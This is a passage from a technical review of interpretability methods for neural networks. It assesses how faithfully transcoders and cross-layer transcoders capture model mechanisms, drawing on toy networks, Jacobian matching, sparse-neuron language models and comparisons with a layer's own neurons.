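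They also ran two broader tests. In one, they removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the relative change in each later feature. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72, so the graph is a useful guide to which features affect which others. But both quantities are absolute values, so the test can't check whether the graph gets the sign of an effect right. The correlation also includes the direct edges that were almost certain to pass.

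The other test applied the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes in their activations. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, even a perfectly scaled prediction would have an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this distance comes from the predicted direction of the change rather than its size.

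Agreement fell considerably over more layers, and the predicted size of the change was sometimes badly wrong, possibly because the normalisation divisors were fixed. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found that Jacobian alignment falls as transcoders grow, which is another sign that lower reconstruction error does not bring a transcoder's mechanism closer to the model's. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results.

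The method fails on some prompts before any intervention. In a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. In other cases, the important computation happens in attention. Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered "B". The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the correct option but did not show how the model had identified that option, because the attention patterns were fixed.

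### From "accountant" back to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied the method to the open Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each. They asked whether a model represents a word before producing it, and whether that representation also shapes the words leading up to it. They call the second effect backward planning.

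The main example is "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that has not appeared yet. The dataset has 458 such descriptions, of which 105 require "an". All the models usually produced "a" where "a" was correct. The two smallest models never produced "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

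In that model's graph, features for "accountant" are already active on the word "is". They feed into features that promote "accountant" or its first letters, which in turn activate features that promote "a" or "an". The graph therefore shows a route from the later word to the article before it. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had similar features, but far fewer of these were active on the "an" examples the models got wrong.

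To test the route, Hanna and Ameisen selected every feature that was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the expected noun or responded to that noun in at least five of the feature's ten strongest examples. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing made "an" less likely, and multiplying made it much more likely. Multiplying random active features did not help, and zeroing random features only occasionally did harm.

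On examples that require "a", both interventions had almost no effect, although about as many of these features were active. The models may produce "a" by default, in which case the noun would matter only when it has to override the default. A feature's presence in a graph is therefore weak evidence that the output depends on it.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, to test the simpler explanation that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly. Zeroing the "accountant" features then did less harm, and multiplying them raised and lowered the probability of the right article equally often. The effect therefore depends on later features, as shown in the graph. But because the test froze all the later features together, it does not show that the ones labelled "a" or "an" were responsible.

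A smaller experiment in Chinese revealed a path that the graphs had missed. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, and the right one depends on the noun. In the graphs for ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun, such as "bird", but often no feature for its particular measure word. Replacing the noun features of one sentence with those of another produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and the rate was generally higher in larger models. Freezing later features roughly halved the effect.

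Part of the influence therefore passed through later MLP layers even where the transcoders had no matching feature. The graph would hide such a step in an error term, which has no incoming edges and so cannot be traced back. The intervention could reveal the step only because it ran in the original model, where the MLP layers could still respond. So a missing feature is not good evidence of a missing mechanism. In a related task about "is" and "are", the researchers found features for small numbers more often than for large ones, and could not tell whether the models lacked the other features or the transcoders had failed to capture them.

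Shortly before the end of a rhyming couplet's second line, the larger models activate features that mark the approaching line ending. Hanna and Ameisen suspected that these features direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the rhyme is. The graph cannot show this because it treats attention as fixed, so they tested it with interventions. On couplets that the models had rhymed correctly, reversing and strengthening these features reduced the share of rhymes to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Diverting five attention heads from the end of the first line also reduced the share greatly, but left it 20 to 30 percentage points higher than changing the features did. Attention from these heads thus seems to explain much of the effect, but not all.

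They then swapped the features for one rhyme sound with those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models ended the line with the new sound about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The evidence for backward planning is therefore much stronger for "a" and "an" than for couplets.

### Replacing all twelve MLP layers in CLIP

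Running every transcoder at once without error terms can work much better than it did for Anthropic's research model. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing it with the text of each candidate label. They trained a transcoder for each of the 12 MLP layers in its image encoder and tested them on icons for abstract concepts such as "angry". Replacing all 12 layers with transcoders lowered the share of correct labels only slightly, from 74.3% to 72.9%.

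This test measures only replacement, although Ding and colleagues present it as a check of faithfulness. It compares labels on unaltered images, so a substitute that had memorised the right outputs for these icons would also pass.

The outputs also changed more than the accuracy figure shows. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but the top label changed on 9.8% of images. Many of these changes must have replaced one wrong label with another or corrected a mistake.

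These transcoders were not very sparse either, with 1,024 of their 49,152 features active at each position. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so 1,024 active features are more than enough to reproduce any linear map exactly, by the same count as for the layer that halves its input. The result is therefore hard to compare with the 50% agreement in the language model, where the CLT averaged 88 active features and the test left out the easiest tokens.

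Ding and colleagues provide better evidence about the mechanism by adding noise to the features on the strongest paths of their circuits. When these features accounted for half of the influence on the correct label, strong noise cut that label's probability by a factor of about seven. The same noise on randomly chosen features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. The experiment shows that the features on these paths affect the label, but not whether they influence one another as the circuit's edges describe.

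## Tests on models whose true mechanism is known

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so researchers can't check the edges of a traced circuit against it. Three experiments avoid this problem by training transcoders on networks whose computation is known. Two of the networks are tiny and artificial, and on both a transcoder produced the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. The third is a small language model with sparse MLP layers, so researchers can compare learned features with the neurons that produced each output.

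### A shortcut for repeated data

Olah trained transcoders to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Each coordinate of a training input was zero or, with a fixed probability, a random number between −1 and 1. Trained on these inputs alone, the transcoder recovered the network's neurons almost exactly. When 5% of the inputs were copies of p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the memorised point from the first section, the transcoder also learned the single feature that memorises p.

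A feature that memorises an input p forms only if the data contain repeats of p and training penalises active features. When Olah varied the share of repeats and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether the feature formed. A rough calculation suggests why. Memorising p replaces three active features with one. If each active feature adds c to the penalty and a share r of the inputs are copies of p, memorising p lowers the penalty by 2c on each copy, or by 2cr averaged over all inputs.

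This saving has to outweigh the errors that the new feature causes on other inputs, but those errors can be tiny. For example, the feature p · ReLU(5 p·x − 14) returns exactly p when the input is p, and outputs zero unless the first three coordinates add up to more than 2.8. Even among random inputs where all three are nonzero, only one in 6,000 exceeds that threshold.

The ordinary features for the first three coordinates must also change, since they would otherwise be active on p. In the experiment, training rotated them until p no longer activated them. The feature for x₁ might become ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), which is zero on p and still correct when x₂ and x₃ are zero. Memorising one point can therefore make a correct feature wrong on other inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₃ is 0, for example, the new feature returns 0.5 instead of 1.

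Both conditions hold for language models. Transcoder training limits the number of active features, and web text is full of licences and notices that recur word for word. But a feature for a repeated passage may still be faithful. Olah thinks language models very likely memorise some data themselves, and if the model has memorised the passage, the feature describes it correctly. The text that activates the feature doesn't show whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did. To find out, one could alter the passage slightly and compare how the layer and the transcoder respond.

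### Jacobian matching

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, builds this comparison into training. It adds the penalty

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's at the same input. (The penalty of Farnik and colleagues instead pushes the entries of a single Jacobian towards zero.)

The effect on a memorised feature is easy to calculate. Take p · ReLU(g p·x − b), where g sets how steep the feature is. At p, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal for the first three coordinates, whereas the memorised feature puts g in all nine places. The penalty is therefore

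3(1 − g)² + 6g²

For the steep feature above, with g = 5, this is 198. The minimum is 2, at g = 1/3, but then the feature returns p only if b = 0, which makes it active whenever the first three coordinates have a positive sum. So the feature must be steep to stay off when it should be off, and this makes the penalty large.

Computing the full Jacobians for every token would be very expensive, since a single layer of Gemma 2 2B has one with 5.3 million entries. Olah instead draws a random vector v and penalises

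‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

Let D be the difference between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. If v is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of ‖Dv‖² is the sum of the squared entries of D, because the cross terms average to zero. Each estimate requires only the responses of the layer and the transcoder to a small change in the input along v.

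In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three coordinates in p remained slightly rotated.

The idea is older than transcoders. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, studied distillation, in which one network learns to copy another. They showed that matching Jacobians is equivalent to matching outputs on noisy inputs. If the noise has variance s² in each coordinate and is too small to cross a kink, the average squared error between a function f and its copy f̂ is

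‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖² + s² ‖J_f(x) − J_f̂(x)‖²

If noise lowers the first coordinate of p from 1 to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1), while the steep memorised feature returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Ordinary reconstruction error would penalise this mistake if the training data included such inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that the size of a Jacobian doesn't depend on a network's architecture, so one can compare the Jacobian of a transcoder with that of a much narrower layer.

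The method is harder to use on a language model for several reasons. Olah warns that a transcoder can artificially match the slopes with features that barely activate. Suppose a feature has activation ReLU(100x₁ − 99.99) and adds 0.01 times this activation to the first output. At x₁ = 1 its activation is only 0.01, so it adds little to an L1 penalty and changes the output by only 0.0001, but it adds 1 to the slope. A tanh penalty discourages this more because it is closer to a count of active features.

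The limit on rank is probably more serious. When few coordinates of a toy input are nonzero, the network's Jacobian has low rank, so a few features can match it exactly, which they usually cannot do for a gated layer. During training, the penalty also gives no gradient for a feature's bias, because a ReLU transcoder's Jacobian depends on the bias only through whether the feature is active. The penalty can therefore change a wrongly active feature's weights but cannot directly raise its threshold.

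Olah describes the results as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in them. They show that unfaithful features can form in a very simple setting, but they don't show how common such features are in real transcoders. Many features of the transcoder on Gemma 3 4B could be unfaithful, given its low Jacobian alignment, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features resembling single neurons account for most of that alignment. But limited rank also lowers alignment, so these findings don't show that the other features have memorised anything.

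### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

The features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) write to several layers, so a CLT can supply a later layer's output without reading anything the layers in between have computed. Georg Lange and colleagues showed this in February 2026 in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

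e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each true XOR sets one first-layer neuron to 1, so i is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a pair of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used eight first-layer features as a lookup table and never activated a feature in the second layer. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and set the outputs of both layers. The other four detected when one XOR was false and cancelled the corresponding first-layer values.

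For example, a lookup feature could be ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen inputs. A graph traced through such a feature would show i coming directly from the inputs. In the real network, i depends on the values computed by the first layer, and if the second layer cannot read them, i is 0 for every input.

Removing a feature, as in the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, would not reveal the mistake. If we subtract the lookup feature's contribution to the first layer's output, the second neuron no longer receives e and g and returns 0, as the CLT graph predicts. To find the missing step, we would have to change e or g while leaving the lookup feature unchanged, and the CLT graph gives no reason to try that.

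Training encourages the shortcut because a feature that is already active can write to more layers with little or no added sparsity penalty. TopK limits only the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors don't count against the limit. Anthropic's penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which grows slowly as layers are added. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a concatenated length of 3, while nine separate features would have a total length of 9.

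Lookup tables become impractical as the number of combinations grows. A two-layer network can compute an AND of ten XORs with 21 neurons, but a lookup table needs 1,024 features, one for each input combination that makes it true. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts may be infeasible in larger problems. Still, CLTs have millions of features, and the penalty depends on how many are active, not on how many exist. Shortcuts for common combinations could therefore survive.

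One commenter asked for inputs, such as values between −1 and 1, on which the CLT's output differs from the network's. The commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange replied that two different circuits can agree even on new inputs, so faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct prediction.

The toy network supports this reply. The four lookup features ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs, sum to i for all inputs between −1 and 1, so no test on such inputs could distinguish this shortcut from the real computation of i. The trained CLT may well be less accurate between its training points. But even the perfect shortcut fails when something else in the model, or a researcher steering it, changes e directly, because the real second layer responds to the change and the shortcut does not.

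### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps in language models?

If early features take over later computation, a CLT should have more active features in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small under matched conditions, with about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers.

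They also traced several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. With an existing CLT, nearly all contributions to the predicted token came from features in the first two layers. With the per-layer transcoders from *Gemma Scope*, the contributions were spread fairly evenly over all layers.

Both patterns fit the theory, but a faithful CLT could produce them too. When several layers only reinforce the same information, a CLT feature should read it at an early layer and write it at a late one. Lange and colleagues therefore call this evidence indirect.

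The most concrete case is the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in lists. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the second group, and its output features connect mostly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers. Judging by the per-layer graph, the model seems to use general grammar with some memorisation on top, but the CLT graph makes it look like pure lookup.

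The present-tense features also respond to text other than the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of such verbs and on none of 20 controls, and steering against them changed "sell" to "selling". So the CLT seems to lack a general feature that can affect the model's output. But a vector that favours one verb form may change the output even if the model does not normally rely on it here. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT could be accurate for this text, and that the per-layer transcoders could have introduced a step that the model doesn't use.

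Later work on a larger model supports part of their argument. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a CLT on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base with 360 active features per token, and let training divide these among the layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features, and the last layer received 0.90. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of features correlated strongly with how hard each layer was to reconstruct when all layers had an equal share (r = 0.85). But layer 3 received 13.8 features although it was easy to reconstruct, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to the ease of writing to later layers. The bias towards early layers is thus present but much weaker than in GPT-2 Small, and the middle layers still have many features of their own.

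Lange and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, penalising an uneven distribution of features across layers. The Qwen results indicate that this would increase the error only slightly, since giving every layer exactly 10 features raised the FVU from 27.07% to 27.64%. It is unknown whether the circuits would be more faithful, because a layer could use its 10 features for something other than the skipped step.

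The remedy they consider most promising is to measure the length of each decoder vector separately and add the lengths up, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers is 9 instead of 3. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. This is only one informal experiment, but it suggests that penalising the length of the joined vector may not be the main cause of the imbalance.

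*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a check that doesn't require a known mechanism. It compares three tests: replacing all the MLP layers with substitutes that read the original model's residual stream, replacing them all with substitutes that read the stream altered by their own earlier errors, and replacing a single layer at a time. Perfectly faithful substitutes would give similar results in all three tests, so disagreement would reveal a problem. However, the CLT for the XOR network would also give similar results, because it makes no errors on the 16 inputs, so agreement wouldn't confirm the mechanism.

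### A language model with sparse neurons

The two toy networks show that a transcoder can go wrong, but they don't show how much it gets right on natural language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories, with MLP layers of the form

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 most active contribute on each token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of 8 known value vectors (columns of V_out), each scaled by its neuron's activation. Each neuron's key vector, the matching row of V_in, determines when the neuron is active.

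A dense model reached the same loss with only 1,024 neurons per layer, but its neurons were much harder to interpret. In a test similar to detection scoring, the sparse model's neurons scored 87% and the dense model's scored 61%. Guessing would score 50%.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. For each true vector, they found the most similar learned vector and averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder's error was 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. Its average similarity to the true value vectors was 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE, and its average similarity to the key vectors was 0.564.

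The ranking was the same in four other settings, each with three training runs. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number on each token. Matryoshka training uses nested dictionaries, so that the smaller ones also work on their own.

| Setting | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder, value vectors | SAE, value vectors | Transcoder, key vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
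| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The relative gain makes the transcoder's recovery look better than it is. A cosine of 0.709 is an angle of 45 degrees, and 0.564 is 56 degrees. Some similarity would also arise by chance, since the closest of 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.24 with a given vector.

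An average of 0.709 could mean that most features are partly right, or that about 60% are perfect and the rest are no better than chance. The difference matters a lot for circuit tracing, because perfect features could be used without correction if they could be identified. The measure can also overstate recovery because it matches keys and values separately. A neuron's key may best match one transcoder feature and its value another, in which case no single feature has recovered the neuron.

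A likely reason the error is only 1% when the vectors are 45 degrees off is that rare neurons hardly affect the error. A neuron active on one token in 10,000 contributes very little to the average error but counts as much as any other in the average similarity. The transcoder may have recovered the common neurons well and the rare ones badly.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the transcoder did better than the SAE despite having the harder task, since the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce. But the transcoder's task was easier in another respect, because it could copy the layer exactly by using V_in and V_out as its weights. The SAE has to identify which 8 of 8,192 overlapping vectors were summed to form its input, and a single linear encoder cannot always do this.

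They point out that the transcoder outperformed the SAE even in the four settings where the transcoder's activation function differs from the layer's. But in those settings, each transcoder feature still has one key and one value, as each sparse neuron does. The transcoder's advantage over the SAE may be smaller in models with dense, gated layers, whose neurons do not have this form.

The absolute values are therefore more informative than the comparison. A perfect solution existed and the dictionary had the right size and sparsity, yet the transcoder recovered the value vectors only partly and the key vectors less well. Circuit edges depend on both kinds of vector, so both inaccuracies affect them. There is little reason to expect better recovery in an ordinary model, where no exact solution exists.

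To study how neurons become polysemantic, Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse one, reaching an error of 0.078. Each sparse neuron is associated mainly with about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron draws mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. Training a transcoder on this dense copy would be a closer test of what transcoders recover in ordinary models. But because the dense layer computes with its own 1,024 neurons, a transcoder that found the 8,192 sparse ones would have recovered the function that the layer learned to imitate, not the steps by which the layer computes it.

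## Transcoder features compared with the layer's own neurons

In the sparse language model of Korznikov and colleagues, only 8 neurons contribute on each token, and most of them are easy to interpret. In an ordinary model nearly all neurons contribute, and the argument for transcoders depends on the assumption that those neurons are poor units of analysis. Two papers from 2026 question that assumption. One traces circuits directly through neurons, and the other compares transcoder features with the neurons of the layers they replace and finds that many of the active features are close copies of single neurons.

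### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues found that circuits for subject–verb agreement were far smaller when built from SAE features than when built from neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the task on Llama 3.1 8B with two changes.

Arora and colleagues' first change was to treat the MLP layer's hidden units as its neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Earlier comparisons used the entries of the layer's output vector, after W_down has mixed the hidden units together. Those entries are coordinates of the residual stream, and nothing in the architecture encourages a concept to line up with one of them. The second change was to rank the units with RelP instead of integrated gradients.

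The researchers ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested the circuits on 40 further pairs. The first score, measured as Marks and colleagues did, is the share of the model's preference for the right verb form that the circuit preserves. The second is the share that remains when the researchers replace the circuit's activations with their averages. A perfect circuit would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

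With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons brought both scores close to perfect. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and each counts separately at each token position. Neurons also came close to SAEs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The paper does not compare neurons with transcoders on the same model.

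The connections in these circuits are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, or about 100 per neuron, to recover more than 80% of the preference. Their test is also a poor check on individual connections, because a neuron drops out only when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections. The score therefore seems to depend on which neurons remain. The tests by Marks and colleagues had the same weakness.

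The team asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. After excluding 12 neurons that are active on every prompt, they found 257 that contributed substantially to the most likely answers. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic's researchers had found the same groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. For five of the six groups, strengthening or reversing the neurons changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

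So single neurons can have large and understandable effects. The match with Claude's six groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers already knew the groups when they hand-picked the 23 neurons, and they also chose the strength of each intervention. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### One gated neuron as two features

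Some neurons in the agreement circuits respond to quite different things when their activations are positive than when they are negative. One in layer 30 is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on Russian nouns and pronouns. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign.

When g is large, the activation σ(g)·u is close to g·u, and its slope with respect to the layer's input is approximately

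u w_gate + g w_up

where w_gate and w_up are the neuron's two input vectors. Strong activations mostly have a positive g, while u is positive about as often as negative. If g and u are both 3, the slope is 3(w_up + w_gate), so the neuron responds to the single direction w_up + w_gate. If g is 3 and u is −3, the activation is −9, and its size grows along w_gate − w_up. The first feature adds the neuron's column of W_down to the output, and the second subtracts it.

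The single direction approximates the true slope best when g and u are similar in size. If the two input vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the true slope and w_up + w_gate is 1 when u = g. It falls to 0.89 when one is three times the other and to 0.77 at ten times. Even in the best case, the activation grows with the square of the input along that direction. Using neurons therefore avoids training a dictionary but loses the transcoder's input-invariant connections.

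Shabalin and Piotrowski make the neurons sparse by keeping the k strongest on each token, usually with k = 32, 64 or 128, and setting the rest to zero. Each MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B then works like a transcoder with 20,480 features whose weights come from the model itself. They cite *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) as earlier evidence that thresholded neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

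### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors have high cosine similarity to the input and output weights, respectively, of the same neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski usually set the threshold at 0.6 or 0.7. The best match among 20,480 random directions in 2,560 dimensions would have a cosine below 0.1, so even the lower threshold excludes coincidences. In most of the transcoders, neuron features also form a separate cluster rather than the upper end of a continuous range of similarities.

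The table shows some of the 13 public transcoders examined, with a threshold of 0.7. Each figure is an average over the layers in one half of the model.

| Model | Share of dictionary, second half | Share of active features, first half | Share of active features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
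| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |

Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. In the second half of the model, they make up between 14% and 59% of the active features across the 13 transcoders, with a median of 51%. The paper's summary claim of over 50% in late layers is therefore true for only about half of the transcoders at this threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, their share in the layer two thirds of the way through each model ranges from 38% to 83%.

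Matching weights would mean little if a feature and its neuron were active on different text. In a sample of pairs with similar decoder vectors, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the neuron's activation to predict whether the feature was active. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The median AUC was about 0.98 for pairs with encoder similarity between 0.7 and 0.85, but only about 0.66 for pairs between 0.5 and 0.7. The lower range contained just 15 pairs, but the result suggests that a threshold of 0.6 is too lenient.

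Even a transcoder feature that closely copies a neuron is more selective than the neuron itself. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical feature of this kind was active about a third as often as its neuron was among the 32 strongest. Transcoders may therefore make some neurons easier to interpret by leaving out their weaker, more mixed activations.

Neuron features are also common in circuits. In the last third of each model's layers, they made up at least 40% of the features in attribution graphs for eight of the nine transcoders tested, and about 38% for the other. In the first third, they made up at most 33%. Neurons in early layers may each combine more concepts, so a transcoder would have more to separate.

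### Which features match the layer's slopes

Copying neurons would be a minor curiosity if the other features described the layer just as well. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski split the transcoder's Jacobian into two sums, one over the active neuron features and one over the rest, and compared each with the Jacobian of the real MLP layer. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian alignments were:

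| Part of the transcoder | Alignment with the MLP layer |
|---|---|
| All active features | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| Other features only | about 0.05 |

The squared alignment is the share of the layer's squared Jacobian that the substitute explains after the best rescaling. The whole transcoder therefore explains about 9%, and the other features alone explain about 0.25%. In five more transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, neuron features again accounted for nearly all of the alignment in late layers, with an exception in the last few.

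A matrix of rank L0 can reach an alignment of at most √(Sₖ/S), which is well below 1, so 0.3 is not as poor as it sounds. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured the layer's own strongest neurons, using as many neurons as the transcoder had active features. In late layers these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders, which took them most of the way to the ceiling. Much of the shortfall from 1 therefore comes from sparsity, but a transcoder still does worse than its L0 requires.

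The neurons have a built-in advantage in this test. Each retained neuron contributes a term copied from the layer's Jacobian on that token, with the correct values of g and u, while a transcoder feature uses the same encoder vector on every token. This difference may explain part of the gap.

Neuron features also have an advantage, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, so a feature that copies a strongly active neuron must match part of it. The low score of the other features is the informative result, but it has two possible explanations that would not count against those features.

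Lower rank alone cannot explain the fall from 0.3 to 0.05. Leaving out the neuron features does lower the rank, and with it the ceiling. At the 0.6 threshold, about 64% of the active features in this layer are neuron features, so about 17 of the average 47 remain. Because the largest singular values come first, the ceiling for 17 features is at least √(17/47), or 60%, of the ceiling for 47.

A feature spread over several neurons might match each of them only weakly, but the small matches add up. Suppose four neurons have perpendicular input vectors, perpendicular output vectors and the same slope s. A feature that combines all four equally has a cosine of 1/2 with each input vector and each output vector. Its inner product with the Jacobian is 4 × (1/2)(1/2)s = s, the same as for a copy of one of the neurons. A faithful combination of strongly active neurons would therefore score well. The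 low score is consistent with features that combine many weakly active neurons, or with features that do not follow the layer's computation.

This evidence concerns only first-order faithfulness, meaning faithfulness under very small changes to the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether transcoder features predict the effects of larger interventions, so the low alignment does not show that removing a non-neuron feature would be uninformative.

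In a preliminary result from two public cross-layer transcoders, features that write more of their output to later layers resemble neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. This is consistent with the concern of Lange and colleagues that such features skip steps, but does not establish that they do.

### A second training run

If a feature describes something real in the layer, a second training run should produce it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than ReLU SAEs.

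Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 features active at a time. They counted a feature as recurring if some feature in the other run had cosine similarities above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. Their counts give the following shares:

| Features in the dictionary | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur | Recurring features that are neuron features |
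|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 94% | 6% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 94% | 5% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% | 62% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% | 48% |

The second and third columns differ sharply. Larger dictionaries also gained little. A transcoder with a million features had about 22,000 recurring ones, barely more than the 20,480 features that the sign-split neurons provide without training.

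However, the result depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 recurring ones, so at least four fifths of its recurring features were not neuron features. Most of the 13 public transcoders use JumpReLU, so this exception is more relevant to judging them than the TopK result. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they can't explain these recurring non-neuron features. Their claim that only neuron features correspond to something stable in the layer is therefore too strong.

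Features that do not recur individually across training runs may also belong to a group whose subspace does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable SAE features contribute little individually, but that groups of them reflect the same low-dimensional subspaces in different runs. For example, the directions (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 span the same space as the four coordinate axes, but the cosine between any of them and any axis is 0.5 or −0.5, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no match. In such a case the subspace may be real although the choice of features within it is arbitrary. Circuits built from individual features would still have different connections in each run.

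### How far features move during training

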